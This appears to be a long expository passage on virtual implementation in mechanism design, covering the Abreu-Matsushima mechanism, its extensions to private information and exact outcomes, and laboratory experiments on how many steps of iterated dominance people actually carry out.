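Suppose a broker who knows the value and the cost joins the buyer and the seller. The broker cares only about money, so he has no type to report, but he submits the K later reports and pays fines like the others. The value is again 20 and the cost 2. The buyer names the cheaper state in every position, while the seller and the broker name the true one. Two of the three reports in each position therefore agree on the true state, and the price is always 10. The buyer pays the fines without lowering the price.

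Without the broker, each position contains two conflicting reports, and the designer can't tell which trader is lying. If the designer followed the buyer's report, the buyer would get the price of 6 in every piece, which is worth about 3.9 on average, while the fines total less than 0.02. The first-deviator fine doesn't prevent this, because the buyer pays it only once. Telling the truth in the first position would only postpone the fine to the second and lose the buyer the lower price in one piece. Following the seller's report would give the seller a similar opportunity when the right price is 6.

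In the game with lists of a's and b's, two players were enough because both got nothing if there was a mismatch. Here, a designer with two players similarly needs an outcome for conflicting reports that a lone liar would not prefer to the outcome the designer wants.

Maskin and Sjostrom set out the corresponding requirement for two-player implementation in Nash equilibrium. Suppose the two players name different states, and the designer must choose an outcome. If player 2's state is the true one, player 1 lied, and must not prefer the chosen outcome to the one the designer wants in that state. If player 1's state is true, the same must hold for player 2. One outcome has to satisfy both requirements, because the designer doesn't know who lied. In most economic settings this is easy, since the designer can leave both players with nothing. It's harder when every available outcome is good for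 one of them.

For the buyer and seller, the outcome "no trade" passes this test. In each of the four states, both traders earn at least 2 from the trade the designer wants, so neither would lie to prevent it.

The possibility of no trade is also why the largest gain in the earlier calculation was 14. With the broker present, the designer needs a fallback only when all three reports differ. That fallback doesn't have to punish anyone, so it could be a trade at 10. Every possible result of the pieces would then be a trade at 6 or at 10, and no one could gain more than 4 by changing it. With a fine of 0.01, the designer would need just over 400 pieces instead of just over 1,400.

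Chen and colleagues use a different mechanism that works for two or more players who value money. Each player first reports their own type, then makes a single report of everyone's types. The designer compares the players' reports in pairs. If the second reports of players 1 and 2 disagree about player 2's type, the designer checks player 2's first report. If it supports player 1, player 2 pays player 1. Otherwise, both pay the designer. Dictator lotteries make the first reports truthful where this matters. The designer uses these lotteries only after a conflict or a challenge, so they are never used in equilibrium and the outcome is exactly the intended one.

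This design avoids the long lists but requires the threat of large payments. Each payment has to exceed the largest difference that a change of outcome could make to any player, although nobody pays in equilibrium. The result concerns Nash equilibrium, not iterated dominance, and covers only monotonic rules. With at least three players, Chen and colleagues can make the payments as small as they like, provided the rule is monotonic even without money.

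### Fines paid in probability

So far the fines have been money, which makes the arithmetic simple. The outcomes in the 1992 paper are lotteries over alternatives, with no separate payments, so Abreu and Matsushima fine a player by changing the lottery. The designer reserves another small probability for an outcome that depends on whether a particular player was the first to deviate. In that event, the player gets a good outcome unless they were the first to deviate, in which case the fine is getting a worse one instead.

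The designer uses dictator lotteries with total probability ε and these rewards with total probability ε². If ε is 0.01, the dictator lotteries have a one in a hundred chance and the rewards have a one in ten thousand chance. The K pieces share the remaining probability equally. Since ε² shrinks much faster than ε, the incentive to make a true first report outweighs the fine once ε is small enough.

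This requires a longer list. Suppose there are three players, and the gap between the good and the bad reward is as large as the largest gain from changing the main decision. Each player's fine then has a weight of ε²/3, so K has to exceed about 3/ε². If ε is 0.01, the list needs about 30,000 pieces, and halving ε quadruples that number. The number of pieces grows only in proportion to 1/ε if the designer can charge money or sets the reward probability as a fixed fraction of ε.

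Fines of this kind can also affect the wrong people, because changing the outcome to punish one player changes it for everyone. If the designer takes money from that player instead, the others lose nothing.

Suppose players 1 and 2 have identical preferences. Player 1 plans to lie in positions 5 and 6, and player 2 plans to lie in position 6, so only player 1 is a first deviator. If player 1 instead tells the truth in position 5, both players become first deviators in position 6 and the designer punishes both. Any outcome that is bad for player 2 is equally bad for player 1, so player 1 doubles their own punishment by lying less. The step in the proof that compares lying with telling the truth at each position therefore no longer works.

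The theorem therefore needs a way to punish players separately, in addition to the conditions on their types. The known results, exact and approximate, in effect assume that every player values some common good, such as money, independently of the rest of the outcome. *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* derives a necessary condition which implies that these assumptions are needed. Where players have identical preferences, the social choice function has to withstand every pattern of misreporting, which rules out some goals that the earlier theorems seemed to allow. Abreu and Matsushima's later paper on exact outcomes, *Exact Implementation* (1994), assumes that the designer can impose small fines on the players.

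## Private information, exact outcomes and shorter eliminations

In the market with a broker, the buyer gained nothing by lying about the value, because the seller and the broker knew it too. Suppose now that only the buyer knows whether the object is worth 20 or 12, and only the seller knows whether it costs 8 or 2 to supply. Each trader's type is then private, and the others can only assign probabilities to it, so they cannot outvote a lie about it.

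The designer still wants a price of 6 if the value is 12 and the cost is 2, and a price of 10 otherwise. The two costs are equally likely. A buyer with a value of 20 who tells the truth always pays 10 and earns 10. A buyer with a value of 20 who poses as one with a value of 12 pays 6 half the time and 10 otherwise, and earns 12 on average. A social choice function is *incentive compatible* if no type of any player can gain on average by imitating another type while everyone else tells the truth. The designer's price rule is therefore not incentive compatible, but a price of 10 in every state is, because no report can change it.

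No change to the game can make the designer's rule work. The high-value buyer can send the same messages that get the low-value buyer the price of 6, and earn 12. If elimination leaves one outcome in each state, each type's surviving strategy is a best reply to the others' surviving strategies, so the high-value buyer must earn at least 12, but the rule allows only 10. Approximating the rule doesn't work either, because a strict gain from imitation remains a gain when the outcome probabilities change very slightly, as Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007) point out in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*.

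The incentive compatibility requirement also extends well beyond iterated dominance. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) covers players who respond optimally to their own expectations, even if these conflict with other players' expectations. Incentive compatibility remains necessary exactly when each type has no reason to imitate another in at least one solution of the mechanism, which can differ from type to type.

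Artemov and colleagues also show how the elimination works with private types. Their mechanism keeps the earlier design, with dictator lotteries of total probability ε and fines imposed through changes in probability, but each player now reports only their own type. A lone lie then changes the piece it appears in, and only incentive compatibility prevents the player from gaining by it. Since the player might still be indifferent between the truth and the lie, the designer gives the dictator lotteries a share of ε² within each piece. If ε is 0.01, the desired outcome has a probability of about 0.99.

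### Types that no lottery can separate

A dictator lottery separates two types that rank lotteries differently. When types are private, the designer can also separate people who want the same things but hold different beliefs. Suppose the broker cares only about money and privately believes that the value is 20 with probability either 0.8 or 0.3. Both types of broker would choose the largest fixed payment, so offering a choice among fixed payments can't separate them. But the designer can separate the buyer's types with the offer at 15, then let the broker bet on the buyer's first report. One bet pays 1 if the buyer reports 20, and the other pays 1 if the buyer reports 12. The optimistic broker expects 0.8 from the first bet and 0.2 from the second, while the pessimistic broker expects 0.3 and 0.7, so they choose different bets.

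This takes an extra round of reasoning, because the broker's bet reveals his beliefs only after elimination has made the buyer's first report truthful.

*Abreu-Matsushima measurability* extends this chain as far as possible. The procedure starts with all of a player's types in one group and separates those that rank fixed lotteries differently. It then splits the groups again by how types rank lotteries whose outcomes depend on which groups the other players' types are in, and repeats this step until no group splits further. A social choice function is measurable if it never distinguishes between types that end up in the same group. If both brokers put the chance at 80 percent and differed only in where they had heard about the object, no bet would separate them, and the designer's rule couldn't depend on which broker was present.

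This condition is necessary because some surviving play treats inseparable types alike. If every surviving play gives the wanted outcome, that outcome must treat them alike too. Suppose every player ignores their type and sends a fixed message. Two types that rank all fixed lotteries alike then share a best reply, so some strategies that treat them alike survive the first round of deletion. Against those strategies, types that the next step fails to separate also share a best reply, and the same argument applies in every later round.

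Measurability can rule out almost every decision rule. Suppose three reviewers each form a private impression of a paper, and each impression is independently unfavourable with probability 0.99. Each reviewer gets a payoff of 1 if the editor makes the decision that most of the impressions support, and 0 otherwise. *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* analyses a game with this structure.

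A reviewer with a favourable impression still thinks there is a 98.01 percent chance that the other two have unfavourable ones, and so prefers rejection, as does a reviewer with an unfavourable impression. With only two outcomes, a lottery amounts to a probability of rejection, and both types want that probability as high as possible. The procedure can't separate the types at the first step, so there is no difference between them to bet on at the next. Only rules that ignore the reviewers' impressions are therefore measurable. Although all three reviewers want majority rule, the editor can't implement it by iterated dominance, even approximately.

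The obstacle comes from the solution concept. In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, each type does the best it can given its beliefs and the strategies that the other players actually use. Serrano and Vohra (2002), in *A Characterization of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, show that a designer can approximate majority rule in this example in Bayesian equilibrium. But the mechanism has to use an integer game or something similar. Duggan (1997), in *Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, had already given an example of a rule that a designer can implement exactly in Bayesian equilibrium but cannot even approximate by iterated dominance.

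A third outcome removes the obstacle to measurability. Suppose the editor can also return the paper without a decision, which is worth 0 to everyone. Each reviewer then chooses between certain acceptance and a lottery with a 1 percent chance of rejection and a 99 percent chance of return.

| Reviewer's impression | Value of certain acceptance | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.0199 | 0.0098 |
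| Unfavourable | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

The two types choose differently, so every rule is now measurable. Serrano and Vohra show that this is usual with three or more outcomes, because a slight change in preferences separates types whose preferences happen to coincide. Incentive compatibility is then usually the condition that matters. But the types may differ only slightly. In this example, if each reviewer is dictator with probability 0.01, the incentive to report truthfully is only about 0.0001.

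### A lie that everyone prefers

Even with three outcomes, a rule can satisfy both conditions and still be out of reach. *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* gives such a rule for the three reviewers:

| Number of favourable impressions | Probability of acceptance | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

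The rule is incentive compatible, even though it perversely rejects a paper that all three reviewers like. If the others tell the truth, a favourable reviewer gets 0.89991 by telling the truth and 0.88416 by lying, while an unfavourable reviewer gets 0.9 for the truth and 0.88407 for a lie.

The reviewers do even better if they all lie together. If all three always report favourable impressions, the editor always rejects, so a reviewer whose true impression is favourable gets 0.9801 and one whose true impression is unfavourable gets 0.9999.

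Iterated dominance can't eliminate this kind of coordination. In any finite mechanism, some joint plan gives the reviewers their highest possible payoff. Each reviewer's part in the plan is a best reply to the other two parts, so no round deletes it. If every surviving play followed the editor's rule, the rule would have to give the reviewers that payoff. But a mechanism that produces the rule also lets all three act as if their impressions were favourable, which gives them a higher payoff. The same contradiction arises if the editor wants only to approximate the rule.

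Takashi Kunimoto and Roberto Serrano found this obstacle and call the condition that rules it out *restricted deception-proofness*. In their example, incentive compatibility already implies this condition for many other probabilities of an unfavourable impression. An editor who can fine the reviewers separately also avoids the problem, because the reviewers' preferences are then no longer identical. The elimination with private types described above requires separate fines too.

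### When everyone almost knows the state

The original theorem assumes complete information, which is an extreme assumption. Kunimoto (2013), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Almost Complete Information*, proved that a designer can still approximate any social choice function when information is almost complete, given three or more players and a small amount of transferable utility. Each player must be nearly certain of the state, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on for enough layers.

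The proof relies on the finite mechanism and strict deletions of the 1992 approach. Each deleted message is therefore worse than some alternative by a definite margin, so a small enough doubt can't reverse the comparison. There are only finitely many rounds, so only finitely many layers of belief matter.

The amount of doubt the mechanism can tolerate depends on ε, the error the designer accepts. In Kunimoto's proof, the tolerable doubt is at most half of ε, and small margins in the mechanism can make it much smaller. Near-certainty must also hold through at least as many layers as there are elimination rounds. A mechanism with 1,401 pieces, like the one for the buyer and seller, would need about 1,400 layers, far more than anyone would ordinarily think through.

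With only two players, incentive compatibility again restricts the designer, even when both players know the state exactly. Kunimoto notes that it amounts to the requirement discussed earlier, that the designer needs an outcome for conflicting reports that neither player would lie to obtain.

### Switching off the lotteries

A designer who can't accept even a small chance of a random outcome can keep the dictator lotteries as a threat and use them only when the reports conflict. If everyone agrees on the truth, the designer carries out the intended outcome with certainty.

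Running the lotteries only after a disagreement weakens the incentive to be truthful. In the 1992 mechanism, a false first report always lowers a player's expected payoff, because the player might be dictator whatever the others say. With this change, a lie that provokes no disagreement has no such effect, so telling the truth is at best weakly better than lying.

In 1994, Abreu and Matsushima showed that with three or more players and arbitrarily small fines, a finite mechanism can implement any social choice function exactly, by iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result in their mechanism.

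Small doubts about the state are a bigger problem. A weakly dominated strategy does as well as its rival against some behaviour, so a slight change in beliefs can make it the better choice. Chen and colleagues point out that, by a 2003 result of Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely, exact implementation of a non-monotonic rule by eliminating such strategies is always vulnerable to this. If the players are slightly less certain of the state, the game can have an equilibrium whose outcome differs from the one the rule prescribes. A designer with such a rule must therefore give up exact outcomes to be protected against small doubts, as virtual implementation does.

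Chen and colleagues' own mechanism relies on Nash equilibrium and a monotonic rule. To switch the lotteries on and off, the designer draws two players at random and treats one player's report of everyone's types as a proposal. The other player's report of their own type can act as a challenge.

| Reports from the two players | What the designer does |
|---|---|
| They agree on a possible state, with no challenge | Carries out the wanted outcome for that state |
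| They disagree, or one challenges the other | Uses the dictator lotteries with a small probability, and otherwise the proposal or the successful challenge |
| The proposal matches no possible state | Uses the dictator lotteries |

Suppose the designer wants the object to be sold for 15 if it is worth 20 to the buyer, and not sold if it is worth 12. If both traders name 20 when the value is 12, the buyer would lose 3 from the sale and can challenge by asking for no sale. A buyer with a value of 20 would never make that challenge, because they would give up a gain of 5. Monotonicity guarantees that someone has a challenge like this whenever the players agree on a false state that leads to the wrong outcome.

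The lotteries never run in equilibrium, but the possibility of triggering them helps rule out wrong outcomes. A player lies about their own type in equilibrium only if the lie can't trigger a lottery, which requires the players' reports to agree. If nobody lies about their own type, the payments for conflicting reports lead everyone to describe everyone else truthfully, so the reports agree in this case too. The players therefore always name a common state. If that state led to the wrong outcome, someone would gain by challenging it. But a challenge would bring the lotteries back and make the first reports truthful, so the common state would be the true one and there would be nothing to challenge.

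Chen and colleagues show that small doubts about the state don't upset this result.

### Reducing the elimination to two rounds

Arya, Glover and Young (1995), in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms*, keep strict dominance and private information but need only two rounds of deletion. Players choose from a small set of messages that doesn't grow as the designer demands more accuracy. These simplifications require the environment to satisfy separability conditions.

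A simple example shows why separability can help. A firm sets budgets for two divisions. Each division head privately knows whether demand is high or low and cares only about their own budget. The firm's budget rule is incentive compatible. Each head reports their type twice, and the firm calculates each budget from that head's second report and the other head's first report.

A head's first report therefore never affects their own budget through the rule. If the firm uses that report in a dictator lottery with any positive probability, a false first report is strictly worse than a true one whatever the other head does, so it is eliminated in the first round. In the second round, each head knows that the other's first report is true, so incentive compatibility makes a truthful second report at least as good as a lie. Another small lottery, based on the second report, breaks any tie in favor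 of the truth.

The firm needs no fine, so the lotteries don't have to outweigh one. Unlike the designer in the 1992 mechanism, the firm can make the lotteries as unlikely as it wants without adding reports. With two types, each head has four possible messages however unlikely the lotteries are.

The example works because the firm can treat the budgets separately. The firm must also be able to afford the combinations of budgets that could arise when a head's two reports conflict. The journal editor can't separate the outcomes in this way, because accepting or rejecting a paper is a single decision for all the reviewers. A reviewer's first report would help determine the decision that the reviewer cares about, and a small lottery might not outweigh the benefit of lying.

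| Assumption relaxed | What the designer can still implement | Rounds of reasoning | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players know each other's types | Incentive compatible and measurable rules, approximately | One per piece, plus one or more for the first reports | Limits on the rule; separate punishments |
| Players know the state for certain | Any rule, approximately, with three or more players | As many as the mechanism needs, with near-certainty at every layer | Small transfers; very little doubt |
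| A small error is acceptable (solved by weak dominance) | Any rule, exactly, with three or more players | Repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies | Small fines; non-monotonic rules are vulnerable to slight doubt |
| A small error is acceptable (solved by Nash equilibrium) | Monotonic rules, exactly | No fixed number; players must reach equilibrium | Threatened payments, which can be small only under stricter conditions |
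| Players can complete a long elimination | Rules that meet separability conditions, approximately | Two | A separable environment |

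## How many steps of reasoning the argument needs, and how many people take

Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism works for players who judge gambles by their average payoff. This matters whenever the designer uses a lottery to split an indivisible decision. Suppose there are 100 positions, the unwanted outcome is worth 200 to a player and the fine is 3. Matching an opponent's b in one position raises the chance of getting the 200 by 1 percentage point, which is worth 2 on average, so the fine should deter it. But many people give small chances more weight than the odds justify. A player who treats 1 percent as if it were 2 percent values the match at 4 and prefers to pay the fine.

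The players must also respond to very small differences in payoff. When Katok and colleagues ran the coordination game with ten pieces and a fine of 50, a point was worth one cent, so a player could gain as little as 10 cents from a step of the elimination. With 201 pieces and a fine of 1, the player could gain as little as five thousandths of a cent.

The players must also believe that the designer will carry out the rules. In the buyer and seller example, suppose the object is worth 20 to the buyer and costs 8 to supply, and the draw makes the seller dictator. The designer must then cancel a sale that every report shows to be worth 12 to the two traders together. If the players expect the designer to let the sale go ahead, they lose their only reason to make a truthful first report.

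The players must not make side agreements either. Suppose the value is 20 and the cost is 2, so the right price is 10, and a broker also submits reports. If the buyer and the broker both name the state with a price of 6 in every position, two of the three reports agree and the designer follows them. The buyer gains about 3.9 on average, while the fines cost each of them less than 0.02. The buyer could pay the broker 1 and both would still be much better off. Fines this small deter a lone liar but add little to the cost of a bribe. The agreement would have to be binding, though, because a broker who had already been paid would do better to tell the truth in the first position and leave the buyer to pay the first-deviator fine alone.

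Finally, each player must believe that the others are rational, that the others believe this of one another, and so on, for a number of levels that grows with the number of pieces. Most of the arguments and evidence about the mechanism concern this condition.

### One more level of reasoning for every a

In the coordination game with ten pieces and a fine of 50, the designer wants both players to choose a throughout, although both would earn more by matching on b. If the opponent starts with a and switches to b for good in piece s, the best reply is to play a through piece s and b afterwards. This gives up 20 in piece s, but only the opponent pays the fine of 50. Playing a for one more piece would give up another 20 and save nothing.

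| Number of a's before the first b | Each player's earnings if both submit this list | Best reply to this list | Earnings from the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 a, then b's | 180 |
| 1 | 140 | 2 a's, then b's | 170 |
| 4 | 110 | 5 a's, then b's | 140 |
| 9 | 60 | 10 a's | 90 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 a's | 100 |

A player who ignores the mechanism submits ten b's. One who expects an opponent to do that submits one a and nine b's. One who expects the single a submits two a's and eight b's, and so on. Game theorists call this *level-k* reasoning. A level-1 player replies to someone who hasn't thought about the game strategically, and each higher level replies to the one below. A player needs ten levels to get from ten b's to ten a's, and would need 100 levels if there were 100 pieces.

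The second column shows why players might prefer not to begin. If both players ignore the mechanism, each pays the fine and keeps 150, compared with 100 if both obey it. Each further step helps a player whose opponent stays put, but leaves both worse off if the opponent takes it too. If both reason nine steps, each ends up with only 60. But if both take the tenth step, neither pays the fine and each gets 100 again.

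A pair who could make a binding agreement would do slightly better still. If one of them opened with an a and both played b after that, they would together lose 40 from the mismatch but pay one fine instead of two. Their total would be 310 instead of 300, and they could share it.

### The exchange of 1992

Glazer and Rosenthal used this game to argue that players would not follow the elimination to its end. Both players can see that the payoff from (b, b) is twice that from (a, a), and each knows the other can see it. That makes (b, b) *focal*, meaning that each would expect the other to aim for it. Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that players "would abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point".

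Abreu and Matsushima replied that conventional decision theory already accepts the logic of iterated dominance, and suggested that a designer could hand out an explanation of the logic with the rules. Their "gut instinct", according to Sefton and Yavaş, was that the mechanism would "not fare poorly".

Their other argument concerned the paradoxes of common knowledge of rationality, which critics had raised as an objection to the mechanism. These paradoxes arise when players move in turn and reason backwards from the end of the game. Suppose the theory predicts that player 1 will open with a, but player 1 opens with b. Player 2 must guess what player 1 will do next. The prediction that player 1 will choose a from here on depends on player 1 being rational and expecting player 2 to be rational, and the opening move has put that in doubt. Player 1 might even have opened with b to create that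 doubt.

In the 1992 mechanism, everyone submits a complete list without seeing anyone else's, so players never have to interpret a surprising move and cannot make one to try to change what the others believe. This answers the paradox well, but Colombo (2003) showed in *The Game Take–or–Play* that similar paradoxical conclusions can arise in simultaneous games with incomplete information. Simultaneous reports may therefore give less protection when the players' types are private.

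The reply also does not change how many steps of reasoning the argument needs. A player who submits ten a's in secret still has to expect the opponent to play at least nine. In 1992 neither side had data on whether people expect this.

### Four, eight or twelve pieces

Sefton and Yavaş ran the first test, at Pennsylvania State University in September 1993. In their version of the game, players chose red or blue. Matching on red paid 480 in total, matching on blue paid 240, and the designer wanted blue. When 12 pairs of students played it once with no mechanism, 22 of the 24 students chose red.

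The main experiment added the mechanism, with a fine of 90. Ninety students took part in three sessions of 30, one with four pieces, one with eight and one with twelve. After a practice round they played 14 rounds for money, each time against a new anonymous opponent. They earned 25 cents per 100 points, an average of $12.60 for a session of nearly an hour and a half.

Sefton and Yavaş chose a fine that would be too small to work if the game were not split into pieces. In an unsplit game with a fine of 90, red is still the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to pick either colour, since it earns 150 on average and blue earns 120. The same fine is large enough for the mechanism to work with six or more pieces, but not with four.

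A second experiment, in March 1994, used 90 more students and a different game. This time both players earned most by matching on blue, but red was safer for anyone unsure what the other player would do. Earlier experiments had found that people tend to settle on red in games like this and earn less as a result. The designer again wanted blue, which was also the outcome that paid the players most. The fine was 160, which is enough with eight or twelve pieces but not with four.

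| | 4 pieces | 8 pieces | 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does iterated dominance predict only blue? | No | Yes | Yes |
| First game: lists with only blue | 29 of 30 in the last round | About 1 in 30 over the last seven rounds, both sessions together | About 1 in 30 over the last seven rounds, both sessions together |
| Second game: lists with only blue | 43% over all paid rounds | 11 of 30 in the first round, none in the last | 38% over all paid rounds |

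The results of the first game were almost the opposite of what the theory predicted. Students played blue throughout the session where the theory did not require it, but hardly ever in the two sessions where it did.

By the second half of each session, more than 97 percent of the lists consisted of some number of blues followed only by reds. The number of blues averaged three or four whether the list had four, eight or twelve pieces, and the small differences between sessions were not statistically significant. Sefton and Yavaş concluded that people carry out the elimination for up to about four steps and then stop. If so, adding pieces makes the designer's position worse, because four blues fill a four-piece list but only half of an eight-piece list and a third of a twelve-piece list.

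The session with four pieces makes it difficult to read each blue as one step of elimination. No list is dominated in that game, so the students who played blue there were not eliminating anything. The payoffs suggest that they played blue because it was safer. The best reply is to copy the opponent's list, but students don't know what that list will be. Compared with copying, a student who plays one blue too many loses 30, while one who plays one too few loses 60, or 150 if the opponent plays only blue. Students therefore have a reason to err towards blue, and a list with three or four blues is already all blue or one piece short of it. Once most students play only blue, a student who plays fewer blues risks a large loss.

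In the longer games, students who play four blues are still far from playing only blue, and two players would earn less if both did so. With twelve pieces, two players who both switch after four blues earn 310 each after the fine, compared with 240 each if both play only blue.

More pieces did seem to help in the second game. Students played more blue with twelve pieces than with eight, both in number and as a share of the list. Nobody in the 1992 exchange had doubted that the mechanism would work when the wanted outcome was also best for the players, yet most lists contained some red, and with eight pieces the blue lists disappeared as students gained experience.

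### When stopping early is the better choice

A player who stops after four a's has not necessarily run out of reasoning power. Going further pays only if the opponent goes further too. In the ten-piece game with a fine of 50, suppose that a quarter of opponents play two a's before switching to b, a quarter play three, a quarter play four and a quarter play five. A player who doesn't know which opponent to expect would earn these amounts on average:

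| Number of a's before the first b | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 115 |
| 4 | 122.5 |
| 5 | 122.5 |
| 6 | 115 |
| 10 | 35 |

A player who works through the whole elimination and submits ten a's earns less than a third as much as one who stops at four or five. The best list has only slightly more a's than other players' lists. Players still have some incentive to add a's, but it is much weaker than the level-by-level calculation suggests. Moving from three a's to four gains 7.5 points on average, compared with 30 points for a player who knows exactly where the opponent will switch.

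Skilled players do adjust to their opponents in this way. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, ran two experiments on games in which players move in turn, and found that experts take advantage of inexperienced opponents who are weak at reasoning backwards. They did so whether they were told the opponent was inexperienced or had to infer it from the opponent's earlier play. The experts could have followed the theory's recommendation, but they departed from it because they had good reason to think their opponents would not follow it.

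This also limits what an explanation of the rules can achieve. Sefton and Yavaş did not give their subjects one, partly because people might have followed it to please the experimenter. They point out that even a player who understands the explanation will act on it only if they believe that the other players understand it too. An explanation would also be more persuasive in the second game than in the first, where the players would be giving up money. In the second game, the designer could truthfully say that the fine would help everyone earn the most possible and that nobody need ever pay it.

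### Moving in turn

If people find the elimination hard to work out, the designer could try to make it easier. Glazer and Perry (1996), in *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, converted the whole 1992 mechanism into a game in which players speak in turn and hear everything said.

Their game needs at least three players and has K + 1 stages. In each of the first K stages, the players take turns to name the whole state. In the last stage, each names only their own type, and these announcements form the reference report. The designer compares the earlier reports with the reference report and fines only the last player whose report differed from it.

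The players solve the game by working backwards from the end. The last person to speak in the final stage tells the truth about their own type, because lying would lose them more in the dictator lottery than it could save them on the fine. The same is true of everyone who speaks earlier in that stage. The players can therefore predict the reference report long before anyone makes it.

The last speaker in stage K is then in the same position as the last mover in the coordination game. This player's report can change the outcome of the stage only if another player has just lied, and in that case telling the truth leaves the liar to pay the fine. The same reasoning then applies backward to the earlier speakers in stage K and to the earlier stages.

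The fine must fall between the same two limits as in the simultaneous version, but the extra fine for each false report is unnecessary. A player who has already lied, and is still the last to have done so, may be indifferent about lying again. But a player who has not yet lied strictly prefers the truth, so the theory predicts that nobody lies.

Glazer and Perry thought people would find this version simpler and more intuitive. They also thought it more practical, because the 1992 mechanism relies on secret reports. A designer often can't guarantee secrecy, especially when the players want to disclose their reports, but can always ask for reports in turn and publish each one as it arrives.

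Glazer and Rubinstein (1996), in *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, explain that a sequential game is easier because it shows players the order in which to compare strategies. They can start with the last move and work backwards, while players in a simultaneous game have to find the order themselves. The comparisons are the same in both games, so the sequential game saves players only the search for that order.

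Some mechanisms have no sequential counterpart of this kind. Glazer and Rubinstein give a two-player example in which elimination has to start with one player's strategies in one state and with the other player's in the other state. No game in which players move in turn and see every move can produce the same outcomes. The 1992 mechanism uses the same order in every state, which is why Glazer and Perry could convert it.

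The sequential version brings back the paradox that Abreu and Matsushima avoided, because players now see each other's surprising moves. Theory alone doesn't show whether the benefit of the guide outweighs this problem.

### What happened with ten pieces

Katok and colleagues compared the two versions at the same university in 2000, using the coordination game with ten pieces and a fine of 50. They ran five sessions of each, with 86 students in the simultaneous version and 88 in the sequential one. Students had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing 17 rounds, the first three for practice. They changed opponents after every round, and most pairs met only once.

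The rematching mattered because, if the same two people had played all 17 rounds together, each could have rewarded or punished the other later, and opening with b would have been a dominated choice only in the last round. However, Katok and colleagues cite an experiment by Clark and Sefton in which the mechanism worked better with fixed partners, in a game where the wanted outcome was also best for both players.

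| | Simultaneous lists | Moves in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Games with the predicted outcome, first paid round | 0 of 43 | 3 of 44 |
| Games with the predicted outcome, last round | 30% | 18% |
| Games with the predicted outcome, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| Undominated play, all paid rounds | 95% | 98% |

The last row measures only the first step of reasoning. In the simultaneous version, it counts lists that start with *a*. In the sequential version, it counts games in which the player who moved last ended with *a*. Nearly everyone took this step in both versions.

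Players again had difficulty later in the list. More than 90 percent of the simultaneous lists consisted of a's followed by b's, with three or four a's on average in the early rounds, about the number of blues that Sefton and Yavaş found. In the sequential version, most players started with b's and changed to a's near the end, as a few steps of backward induction would suggest.

Unlike most of the earlier students, these players kept changing their lists, and by the last round the typical list was mainly a's. Katok and colleagues suggest that the players learned to eliminate more strategies as they played, perhaps just by adjusting towards whatever would have done better against their recent opponents. It isn't clear why this didn't happen in 1993. The incentives in the twelve-piece session had been similar, with a fine 2.25 times the value of matching in one unwanted piece, compared with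 2.5 times here. The number of blues in that session did rise between the first and second halves, but it had levelled off by the end.

Chance differences between groups may be part of the answer. Five groups played the simultaneous version with the same rules and payoffs, but over the last seven rounds the shares of games with the predicted outcome were 59, 33, 23, 0 and 0 percent. Students in a session learn from one another, so a good start can lead more of them to play as predicted. Sefton and Yavaş ran only one session for each number of pieces in each game, so the better result with twelve pieces than with eight in their second game could reflect the particular students as much as the number of pieces.

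The guide built into the sequential version did not help. The simultaneous version did better on every average that Katok and colleagues compared by session, although only the difference in the share of a's in the last seven rounds approached significance (p = 0.076).

### Who was right

The evidence favours Glazer and Rosenthal on the question the two sides argued about in 1992. First-time players of the mechanism almost never produced the outcome that the theory predicts. Even after 13 paid rounds, 70 percent of games in the more successful version failed to produce it. The failure was also specific to long chains of elimination. Katok and colleagues describe a study by Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta in which most players chose as the theory predicts when a game needed one or two rounds of elimination, but far fewer did when it needed three.

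Glazer and Rosenthal were less accurate about *how* the mechanism would fail. They expected players to give up on the logic and go to the focal outcome, but most players followed the logic for several pieces before switching to the focal choice. A designer therefore got part of what they wanted. If both players switch after four pieces out of ten, 40 percent of the decision is made as the designer intended, compared with almost none without the mechanism. That is still well short of virtual implementation.

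Abreu and Matsushima could also reply that the first game is an unusually hard test, because obeying the mechanism costs both players money. A designer usually wants something more natural, such as a true report. Truth may itself be focal, and then the tendency Glazer and Rosenthal described would help the designer. Neither laboratory study can settle this, because in both the designer already knew which choice to reward, so there were no dictator lotteries and no state for the players to report. The closest evidence comes from Sefton and Yavaş's second game, where the outcome the designer wanted was also best for the players. In that game, at most 43 percent of the lists in any session were fully blue.

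### Two steps and a large fine

A designer who doubts that people can complete a long elimination could use fewer steps and a larger fine. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) tested such a design in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*. They said they kept the backward reasoning to two levels because of the two earlier experiments. Their mechanism follows a proposal by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who built on work by John Moore and Rafael Repullo.

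A seller chooses how much effort to put into a good. High effort costs 120 and makes the good worth 260 to the buyer. Both know the value, but a court can't verify it. The buyer announces a value, and the price rises with the announcement. If the buyer truthfully announces 260, the price is 190 and each of them gains 70.

The seller can accept the price or challenge the announcement. A challenged buyer immediately pays a fine of 250 and gets a new offer to buy at 5 more than the announced value. If the good is worth 260, a buyer who announced 260 would refuse to pay 265, but a buyer who announced 240 would gain 15 by accepting the offer at 245. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the price and the 250. If the buyer refuses, there is no sale and the seller also pays 250.

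A selfish buyer would accept the new offer after a challenge. Knowing this, a selfish seller would challenge every understatement, so the buyer would never understate the value. In the experiment, at the University of Melbourne in 2009, buyers often understated the value by a small amount. When sellers challenged, buyers refused the new offer about 80 percent of the time. Sellers expected this and rarely challenged small lies. In the second half, traders could opt out of the mechanism, and in most cases they did.

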